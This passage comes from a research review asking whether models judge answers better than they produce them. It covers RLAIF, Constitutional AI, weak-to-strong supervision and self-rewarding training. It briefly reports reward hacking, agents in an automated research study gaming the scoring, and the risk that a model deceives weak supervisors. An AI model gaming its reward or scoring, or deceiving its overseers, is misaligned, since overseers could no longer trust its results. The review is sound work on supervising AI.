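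The gains were much smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on general reasoning questions, many of which had no answers that a program could check. The 4B model went from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and didn't improve on grade-school word problems. It had less room to improve on these tests than on the puzzles, so poor judgement may not be the only reason the gains were small.

### Where the claim holds

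Only the study of facts includes leading models from 2026 (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and developers have since released stronger ones. The newest judges of proofs are from 2025, and the two 2026 studies of mathematics and logic puzzles trained only open models with at most 12 billion parameters. In the table, "holds" means that a model's verdicts carry substantial information about answers that it often fails to produce.

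| Task and models | Same-model claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, during fine-tuning of eight open models | Holds for a time | Davidson and colleagues: verification came before recall, and the difference usually closed |
| Real facts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Holds when someone else proposes the answer; unmeasured for the models' own answers | Davidson and colleagues: an acceptance multiplied the odds by 2.3 and 4.8 |
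| Real facts, GPT 5.4 Nano | Fails | Davidson and colleagues: verdicts were worse than chance |
| Sudoku, smaller open models | Fails | Song and colleagues: only the largest models gained much from filtering |
| Problems with known answers, 15 models up to GPT-4o | Mixed | Zhou and colleagues: judging usually tracked solving, and strong generators' errors were hard to catch |
| Competition proofs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably holds, though the solutions came from three models | Pandit and colleagues: 90% and 86% balanced accuracy on whole solutions |
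| Competition proofs, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B | Fails | Pandit and colleagues: close to chance, accepting nearly every step |
| Logic puzzles, Gemma 3 1B | Fails | Qi and colleagues: 51% accuracy, and almost no gain from self-training |
| Logic puzzles, Gemma 3 4B and 12B | Weak at 4B, stronger at 12B | Qi and colleagues: self-training helped both, and 12B nearly matched correct labels |
| Proofs and long reasoning, leading models of 2026 | Unmeasured | None of these studies tests it |
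| Conceptual research and other work without agreed answers | Unmeasured | No ground truth to score the verdicts against |

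## Training experiments with AI feedback

A generator may improve after training on a model's judgements because judging is easier than generating, because the judge is a stronger model and training passes on some of its knowledge, or because the judge has information the generator lacks, such as written principles, a reference answer or the result of running a program. An improvement supports the claim that evaluation is easier than generation for the same model only if a stronger judge and added information can't account for it. Most experiments with AI feedback involve a stronger judge, added information or both.

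### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLAIF to train a model to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harm. A model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only for helpfulness would also help with harmful requests. Adding human labels for harmlessness had made models evasive, because labellers rewarded replies that avoided the subject.

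They began by having the helpful model criticise and revise its own replies. For example, when they asked it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then asked what was harmful or illegal in that reply, and it answered that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. They then asked it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. They did four rounds of critique and revision for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each round. People had written about 42,000 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest.

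Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, using supervised learning. They included some of the helpful model's replies to harmless prompts so that the new model would stay useful.

Self-correction worked here, although Jie Huang and colleagues found that it tended to lower accuracy on reasoning problems. One likely reason is that the prompts were designed to produce harmful replies, so a model that assumed its first reply was bad would usually be right. The model was also already able to write a harmless reply when asked. Bai and colleagues report that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models revised their replies about as well without a critique. The instruction to remove harmful content therefore seems to have mattered more than the model's ability to find its own faults.

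For the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a judge, usually a pretrained model with no further training, chose between them according to a randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge's prompt also included a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities for the two replies, which worked much better than using only the winner. They combined these 183,000 AI comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then followed the same procedure as in RLHF.

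When the judge reasoned before choosing, its reasoning usually ended by naming a winner. Its probabilities were therefore close to 0% or 100%, and generators trained on them gave more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits a probability of 99% by scoring the two replies 4.6 points apart, and a probability of 60% by scoring them only 0.4 points apart.

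Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons between replies from these and other models. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels. With too much training, however, the models trained with AI feedback became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

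The comparison with human labels wasn't entirely fair. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that engaged with the request over equally harmless evasive ones. The human training labels were collected earlier, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think these labels probably taught the reward model to favour evasion. Part of the advantage of AI feedback may therefore be that researchers can change the standard by rewriting a few principles instead of collecting new human labels.

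The improvement probably isn't due to a stronger judge, since the judges and generators came from the same series of models. The principles did add information about which behaviour Anthropic wanted. But the model could already produce that behaviour, so the experiment gives little evidence about tasks on which it can't write a good answer. Bai and colleagues say that this kind of supervision may work for more powerful systems if the supervisor stays aligned with people's goals and its capabilities keep up with those of the system it supervises.

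### AI labels against human labels

In *Constitutional AI*, people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced all the human preference labels with AI labels and compared the two methods directly on summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. The generator was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 that they used, and the judge was usually the much larger PaLM 2 L.

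Lee and colleagues gave the judge instructions, a text and two candidate replies. In the best setup for summaries, the judge first wrote out its reasoning. They then read off the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the preferred reply. Because the order of the replies can influence a judge, they asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the probabilities for each reply. If a judge gives 90% to whichever reply comes first, each reply averages 50%, which indicates no preference. If it gives one reply 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, that reply averages 60%.

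This correction mattered most for small judges. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of each pair, PaLM 2 L still chose the same position for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so for 56%. The small judge agreed with people on 62.7% of the summary comparisons, and the large one on 78.0%. The human labellers had been confident about these comparisons, so the typical comparison would probably be harder.

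A reward model then learned from the averaged probabilities. In a second version, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, there is no reward model. A judge rates each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating according to its own probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y).$$

If a judge assigns a probability of 20% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the reward is the average, 7.1, which becomes about 0.36 after rescaling to run from −1 to 1. The average distinguishes between replies that would both get a 7 if the judge gave only its most likely score. Direct RLAIF also avoids the problem that a reward model, trained on the starting generator's replies, can become out of date as the generator changes.

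People compared the trained models' replies with those of the fine-tuned model from which training started. The trained models tended to write longer replies, which people often prefer, so Lee and colleagues also estimated win rates for replies of equal length.

| Task and training | Judge | Win rate over starting model | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, RLHF | People | 73% | 61% |
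| Summaries, RLAIF | PaLM 2 L | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, RLAIF | PaLM 2 XS | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries, direct RLAIF | PaLM 2 XS | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful replies, RLHF | People | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies, RLAIF | PaLM 2 L | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies, direct RLAIF | PaLM 2 XS | 66% | Not reported |

Training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback (RLHF) for summaries and helpful replies. It worked better for harmlessness, with people rating 88% of the resulting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model, even though the reward model trained on AI labels was slightly worse at predicting which replies people preferred (69.7% against 72.1%). The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier work, so they may have had the weaknesses that Bai and colleagues describe. For summaries, too, the more accurate of two reward models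 trained on AI labels produced the worse summarizer. A judge's agreement with existing human labels is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful the judge will be in training.

The runs with PaLM 2 XS as the judge bear most directly on the same-model claim, because a judge the same size as the generator has no greater general capability to pass on. In the summary experiment, replacing the large judge with the small one barely changed the result, and the estimated win rates for summaries of equal length were identical. This result is expected if a judge only has to do better than chance, since even the small judge's 62.7% agreement is well above 50%.

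However, developers had trained the two small models in the summary experiment differently. The judge had learned to follow instructions in general, while the generator had learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. People preferred the RLAIF summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time, so imitation had probably taught the generator to write worse summaries than it could. The judge may have improved the generator mainly by steering it away from these poor examples.

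In the direct run on helpful replies, the judge was the same model as the starting generator, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues call this strict self-improvement, and it is the best evidence in their experiments for the same-model claim. However, they told the judge to look for helpfulness and honesty, which adds a little information. Giving the starting generator the same instructions would show how much of the improvement they account for. Lee and colleagues also chose the final version of each generator from four candidates by having another model compare the candidates' replies with the starting model's and by reading about a dozen examples themselves. This selection could have added a little outside judgement.

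### Better feedback or better examples

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) is the main challenge to AI feedback. Many open models at the time were trained first to imitate replies by GPT-3.5, then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage improved them a lot, and developers credited the feedback. Sharma and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the replies used in the first stage.

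The experiments used several open models and the same set of user requests. One version of each model was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's replies to 10% of the requests, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences between replies to the other 90%. Another version was trained to imitate GPT-4's replies to all the requests, without feedback. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's replies to 805 new requests against those of an older OpenAI model.

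Sharma and colleagues found that adding feedback from GPT-4 usually raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4 alone did at least as well for every model they tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. They also tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, on the open model Mistral 7B. PPO raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and about 20 for imitating GPT-4, although they suspect that limited computing power reduced PPO's gain.

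A likely reason is that feedback can only reinforce existing replies. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible replies, ranked from worst to best. The student's replies centre on the 40th percentile and the teacher's on the 80th. Feedback makes the student choose its better replies more often, but hardly any of them are as good as the teacher's typical reply, so imitating the teacher works better. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the earlier formula for choosing between two answers expresses the same limit.

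The result is somewhat less certain because only language models rated the replies. Sharma and colleagues point out that using GPT-4 as both judge and evaluator should favour models trained on its feedback, and imitation did well anyway. But GPT-4 may also favour replies written in its own style, which a model that imitates GPT-4 would learn. The experiments with Claude have the same problem, because Claude was teacher, judge and evaluator.

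People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one. A model judge, however, has to read the request and both replies, and Sharma and colleagues note that this may take more computation than writing a reply. In the summary experiments by Lee and colleagues, the summaries averaged about 160 characters. To compare two of them, the judge read about 830 tokens and wrote about 60 tokens of reasoning, then repeated the process with the summaries in reverse order.

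Given Sharma and colleagues' result, we shouldn't count improvements from a stronger judge as evidence that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The result could also account for much of the improvement in Lee and colleagues' runs with the large judge, since they did not have that judge write the training examples. It explains their runs with the small judge less well. Developers of the most capable model also can't rely on imitation, since they have no better model to imitate. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their claim to human feedback, because people often prefer answers they would not take the trouble to write. They still think AI feedback could work well if the preferences are good and the generator explores enough.

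### A judge much weaker than the generator

Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration that RLAIF works when the judge is substantially weaker than the generator. The closest experiment is in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025), which used OPT-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, as the judge to train models with up to 13 billion.

Tao and Li split about 100,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies in half. They trained the judge on one half with DPO, then had it label the other half without seeing the human choices. The judge scored each reply by how much this training had raised the reply's log-probability. They then trained one copy of a larger model on the judge's labels and another copy on the human labels for the same pairs. As a stand-in for true quality, they scored both models' replies with a separate reward model built on Mistral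 7B.

The models trained on the weak judge's labels scored slightly higher than those trained on human labels at every size. At 1.3 billion parameters, they scored 4.84, compared with 4.63 for human labels and about 2.2 for the untrained model. Over five further random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. Tao and Li report variances of 0.12 and 0.14 between those runs, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. The results support their claim that weak feedback can match human labels more strongly than their claim that it can exceed them. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of model, the results were also close to even.

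It is surprising that the judge did so well, because it agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. The explanation is in which pairs it got wrong. When the judge agreed with people, the reply it chose scored 2.27 points higher than the other on average. When it disagreed, its choice scored only 0.36 points lower. Averaged over all pairs, its choices were therefore better by

$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

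points, which is about 80% of the 1.52-point advantage for human choices. If the judge had made the same number of errors at random, its choices would have been better by only $(0.606 - 0.394) \times 1.52$, or about 0.32 points. Tao and Li tested random errors too, on the model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Labels | Agreement with people | Average advantage of the chosen reply | Score after training |
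|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 1.52 | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| Human, with random errors | 60.6% | about 0.32 | 3.91 |

So agreement alone can badly understate how useful a judge is. The earlier formula for choosing between two answers gives every mistake equal weight, but when quality varies by degree, a judge can be wrong about many near-ties and still train a generator well.

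Some of the improvement came from imitation rather than comparisons. Before using DPO, Tao and Li fine-tuned each generator to imitate the replies the judge had chosen. Without that step, training with the weak judge raised the score to 3.83 instead of 4.84, so imitation contributed about 1.0 of the 2.6 points. Imitation also helps explain why a generator improved to 4.01 even when it was trained only on pairs where the judge had disagreed with people. The replies the judge chose in those pairs still averaged 5.17, far above the untrained generator's own replies.

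The small judge succeeded because it had learned from human comparisons. GPT-4, which had only written instructions, produced a slightly worse result (4.52). Even when trained on only a sixteenth of the data, about 6,000 comparisons, the small judge produced labels that worked about as well as human ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can extend human judgements to examples people haven't labelled, but weak evidence that a small model can supervise a larger one on its own.

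It also leaves much of the weaker-judge claim untested. Other models had already written the replies, so the small judge never ranked the 13-billion-parameter model's own outputs, and that model couldn't search for replies that the judge would overrate. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' mistakes are harder to catch, which suggests that those outputs would have been harder to rank. The replies were also short conversational ones that crowdworkers could read and compare.

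### Models that judge themselves

*Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that models can evaluate text more easily than they can generate it. Pang and colleagues argue that a generator has to create the structure and meaning that an evaluator finds already in the text. Their first test used FLAN-T5, a family of small Google models trained to follow instructions. The models wrote sentences that had to include given concepts such as "dog" and "frisbee", then judged whether their sentences met the requirement. At every size, they judged more accurately than they wrote, by about 15 percentage points for the smaller ones. As with other such comparisons, the gap is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the models would have been if they had approved every sentence. Pang and colleagues call the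 experiment preliminary.

The researchers then trained the models on their own judgments. For reasoning questions, a copy of the original model judged whether each answer was correct, giving a reward of 0 or 1. For translations and summaries, the copy gave a rating from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning raised the average accuracy of a 780-million-parameter model by 5.6 percentage points over 12 reasoning tasks. The judge was no stronger than the generator and had no reference answers or detailed principles, so the experiment is an unusually close test of the claim that the same model can evaluate answers more easily than it can generate them.

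The improvement varied a lot, and some of it may not reflect better reasoning. On a yes-or-no task about who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.9%, only just above guessing. Training may partly have taught the model to give an answer in the right form. With correct answers as the reward, the model reached 72.2%. When Pang and colleagues trained one model on five tasks and tested it on five others, average accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

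They kept the judge fixed to make training stable, but note that it may no longer be good enough once the generator has improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change too. A single model, Llama 2 70B, wrote several replies, scored them and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO, and the updated model did the scoring in the next round. After three rounds, it beat a version of GPT-4 on a leaderboard for following instructions, and Yuan and colleagues report that its judging had also improved. They hoped this approach could make judges better than the people whose preferences the judges learned from.

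Later researchers saw the judge as a weakness. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking, in which the generator gets high scores without doing what its developers want. The survey describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model not only answers and judges but also evaluates its own judgements, and training then favours the better ones. This may help if a bad judgement is easier to recognise than a bad answer, but all three roles still draw on the same knowledge, so a model that has learned a misconception could repeat it in an answer, approve the answer and then rate that judgement as correct.

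A simple kind of self-reward shows how the improvement can run out. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses repeated training in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to a reply. The model doesn't read and assess the reply, so the analysis concerns repeated sharpening and not self-evaluation in Pang and colleagues' sense. If each round reached its optimum, it would raise every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescale, and after $T$ rounds the model would be

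$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{(1 + 1/\beta)^T}.$$

With $\beta$ at 1, five rounds give an exponent of 32. Suppose a model gives the right answer 55% of the time on seven in ten questions, and a particular wrong answer 55% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy starts at 52%. After five rounds, it gives its most common answer to every question more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy levels off at about 70%. Even switching to a perfect judge would then hardly help, because the model almost never produces a correct answer to the remaining questions.

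Accuracy can also fall. A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so this reward tends to favour short replies. A 100-token explanation whose tokens each have a probability of 90% is about 1,200 times less probable than a five-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 50%. If the model needs the explanation to reach the right answer, repeated rounds could first make it more consistent and then less accurate.

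Pang and colleagues compared their own method with an existing one that samples several answers from a model and fine-tunes the model on the most common one. On the small model they used, the existing method raised accuracy on a few tasks but caused large declines on others, from 31.9% to 11.7% on counting objects and from 35.2% to 13.1% on a seven-object logic task. Earlier researchers had used it with more success on a model with 540 billion parameters, so the declines may have more to do with small models than with self-training in general.

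### Giving the judge more to work with

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution separately. This could make judging easier, since a wrong step may be obvious even when the whole solution looks convincing.

Another approach is to give the judge a rubric for each prompt, which is more specific than Bai and colleagues' principles for any conversation because it lists what a good reply to that prompt should contain. For the person panicking about tomorrow's presentation, a rubric might require the reply to acknowledge the stress, suggest a single run-through and help choose the main points. The judge checks each item separately, and the reward is the share of items that the reply satisfies, perhaps with more weight on the important ones.

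Whether success with rubrics supports the premise depends on who writes them. If a doctor lists the warning signs that a medical answer must mention, the judge only has to check for them, and the improvement comes largely from the doctor's knowledge. If a stronger model writes the list, training passes that model's knowledge to the generator, much as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. A generator that improves by following rubrics it wrote itself would be better evidence for the same-model claim. In every case, the reward covers only what is on the list, so a reply can satisfy every item and still contain a serious error.

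*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a system that also trains the judge. The developers trained a model to verify whole proofs instead of relying on final answers. A verifier rewarded only for correct verdicts could still support them by reporting faults that don't exist, so the developers added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults are real. This check relies on the premise that evaluation is easier than generation, which is most plausible when the task is to confirm a specific fault that has already been pointed out.

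The verifier then provides the reward for training a proof generator, which also learns to look for problems in its own proofs and fix them before it finishes. As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to verify, so the developers use more computation to check them and train a better verifier on the results, without new human labels. They report strong results on competition mathematics and conclude that language models can learn to evaluate their own complex reasoning, but say significant challenges remain before such systems can solve research-level problems.

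This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably teach it to judge solutions. DeepSeek's developers made judging a separate training goal instead of assuming that a model good at writing proofs would also be good at judging them. The result shows that developers can train a useful judge of proofs, but not that a model is naturally better at judging proofs than at writing them.

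A verifier can find more mistakes if it uses extra computation to make several attempts. If it has a 30% chance of noticing a particular mistake each time it reads a proof, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 16 attempts will find the mistake 99.7% of the time. Developers can then train the verifier to find in one attempt what it previously found in 16. But if it never notices a certain kind of mistake, more attempts don't help. It will label proofs with those mistakes as correct, and both the next verifier and the next generator will learn from the labels.

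## Training experiments with weak supervisors

A model trained on a supervisor's labels may learn to overlook the kinds of mistakes the supervisor never notices. Weak-to-strong supervision depends on the student catching mistakes its supervisor misses. Burns and colleagues tested whether students do this, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

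### Language, chess and reward modelling

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" converted 22 standard language datasets, on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects, into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. For chess, the models had to name the best move in a puzzle, so the teacher supplied moves rather than evaluations of moves. For reward modelling, the student learned to predict which of two replies a labeller had preferred, using the human comparisons that trained ChatGPT's reward models.

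| Task | PGR from ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every combination, but they gained least on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. For example, if a teacher predicts the labellers' choices 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would reach 75%, a PGR of 0.1 means that the weakly supervised student recovers a tenth of that gap and reaches only 61.5%. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

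"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" leaves open why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. One possibility is that the student already understands sentiment or common sense from pretraining, but has a much vaguer idea of what ChatGPT's labellers prefer. An extra stage of training supports this. Before seeing any weak labels, the student learned to write the replies in the comparison data, without being told which had won. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. However, some of those replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from better examples than its teacher could have provided.

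The ground truth for reward modelling is only the labellers' preferences. A student with a PGR of 1 would reproduce them as well as a model trained on them directly, including any mistakes they contain. Burns and colleagues also did not train a generator against any of these reward models, so the experiments don't test the optimisation claim.

### Letting the student disagree

Their most successful remedy on the language tasks was to let the student trust itself. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student's probability $f(x)$ towards the teacher's label $f_w(x)$. The auxiliary confidence loss pushes it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer, $\hat{f}(x)$, rounded to 0 or 1:

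$$\text{loss} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. The student's 80% rounds to 1, so with $\alpha$ at 0.75 the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or about 83%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 30%.

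The method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student. GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it lowered accuracy on some datasets. Like sharpening, it reinforces the student's existing tendencies, so it should help most when the student is better at the task than the teacher. It also uses outside knowledge, because it sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch comes out as "yes", which matches how the researchers had balanced the datasets.

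"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles. The teacher labels puzzles to train a slightly larger model, which labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Using two intermediate models improved the results, especially for the largest students. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This makes sense, since only in chess did a wider gap between teacher and student lower the performance gap recovered (PGR).

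The chess results also show a weakness of PGR. Some students with much weaker teachers ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR compares the student with its teacher, so it can be positive even when the supervision has made the student worse.

### Errors the student can copy

On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, because it learned the task and then the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

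Some of what the student learned didn't appear in its answers. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to read the correct answer from a model's internal activations. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, but training the classifier still required correct labels.

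Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, which is surprising because they were trained to imitate it. This is encouraging, but it may depend on the kind of mistakes a small language model makes. To test this, the researchers made artificial labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. When the teacher was a linear classifier using some of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce it exactly, the student barely improved on it. One would expect this from the bound by Charikar and colleagues, in which the student gains only from errors it fails to reproduce.

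They then made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to each question that presented the teacher's answer as someone's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. The teacher was as accurate as before, so nearly all of the benefit had depended on the student finding the teacher's mistakes hard to predict.

That is a serious problem for the analogy with human supervisors, and Burns and colleagues list it first among the ways the analogy fails. A model that has read a vast amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models.

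The other main concern in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is that the pretraining data may have contained the tasks. A student could have seen good answers to simple science questions online, whereas a superhuman model's most valuable knowledge may never appear in human writing. In a partial check, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a newer vision model that had learned only from unlabelled images. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. The effect therefore doesn't require the student to have seen the answers in text.

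Both differences probably make the published results look better than they would with human supervisors. As one test, the researchers suggest having children of about nine supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results are similar. Their wider plan also assumes that a pretrained model has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its supervisors.

### From easy problems to hard ones

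People can be reliable supervisors on some problems and unable to help with others. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues tested whether an evaluator trained on easy problems can supervise a generator on hard ones. They expected that it could, on the premise that evaluation is easier than generation.

The researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The models could learn from solutions at levels 1 to 3, but saw only the questions at levels 4 and 5. The evaluator scored solutions, mainly by judging their steps, and the researchers used the scores to weight a vote on the final answer. Suppose three of five solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.7 each. The answer 12 wins a majority vote, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.4 to 0.6.

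Weighted voting beat majority voting, and by a wider margin on the hard problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of 500 test problems when an evaluator chose among 1,024 solutions. Majority voting among 256 solutions reached 46.0% at best for a model of that size trained on easy problems. An evaluator with 7 billion parameters also improved the 34-billion-parameter generator's answers, which is good evidence for the weaker-judge claim on problems harder than any the evaluator had trained on. An evaluator trained only on introductory programming problems also raised the share of interview-level programming problems solved, from 3.3% with one attempt to 10.7% when it chose the best of 16.

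Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do. This is plausible, but the gain on hard problems may be larger partly because there is more room for improvement there. Their generators also generalised fairly well. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of the test problems when trained only on easy problems, compared with 31.4% when trained on all difficulty levels.

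The gains on hard problems were much smaller when the researchers trained a generator against the evaluator with reinforcement learning.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter generator | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems, using correct final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, with the evaluator's scores | 53.8% | 16.0% |
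| Repeated DPO on all problems | 49.6% | 10.7% |

The overall averages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% amounts to about three problems. Training without the evaluator had already produced one of those three. With a different set of training solutions, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, but training only on correct answers to easy problems had already raised it to 14.1%. Repeated DPO on all the problems made the generator worse at hard ones than it had been at the start. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems of every difficulty level, which developers couldn't do if nobody knew the answers to the hard ones.

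The evaluator clearly helped to choose among a fixed generator's solutions, but the evidence that it could train the generator to solve hard problems is weak. Burns and colleagues found a similar limit without an evaluator. Models they fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on puzzles in general, but not on the hardest ones.

### Automated research on the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a student model with 4 billion parameters using a teacher with half a billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97, almost the whole gap, in five more days at a cost of about $18,000.

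The two efforts weren't equal, because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent methods, while the people were tuning published ones. Still, the result shows that the low PGRs from ordinary fine-tuning aren't a fixed limit on what weak labels can elicit.

One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, weighs the teacher's label against the untrained student's prediction. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher labels B as better. If the method estimates that the teacher is right 60% of the time on similar examples, the odds on A become $4 \times (0.4/0.6)$, or about 2.7 to 1, so A is still more likely to be better, at 73%. If the estimate is 90%, A's probability falls to 31% and the method keeps the label B. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then uses the student's new predictions to correct the labels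 again.

This calculation also suggests why the method did little in production. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data and training system, and the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They explain that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. If the student had given A only a 52% chance in the first case above, the corrected figure would be 42%, and the teacher's label would have stood. They suspect that asking only for a single-letter choice between the replies was not a good way to elicit the model's preferences.

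They also took two ideas the agents had found on the preference task and applied them to judging mathematics and code, adjusting only the settings. The best-performing idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the untrained student's judgement, which was much poorer there.

These transfer tests matter more than the headline figure. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so the labels still guided their search. Developers supervising a superhuman model would have no such score. The agents also sometimes gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

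In all three tasks, the student learned to judge work, either by picking the better reply or by deciding whether a piece of mathematics or code was correct. Nobody compared this with its ability to write replies, proofs or programs, so the study tests whether developers can use a weak judge to train a strong one but provides little evidence on whether judging is easier than producing. Wen and colleagues do report informally that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. This supports the claim that checking takes less effort than producing, though they expect ideas to be harder to check if developers reward agents only for results.

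### Asking a weak model for critiques

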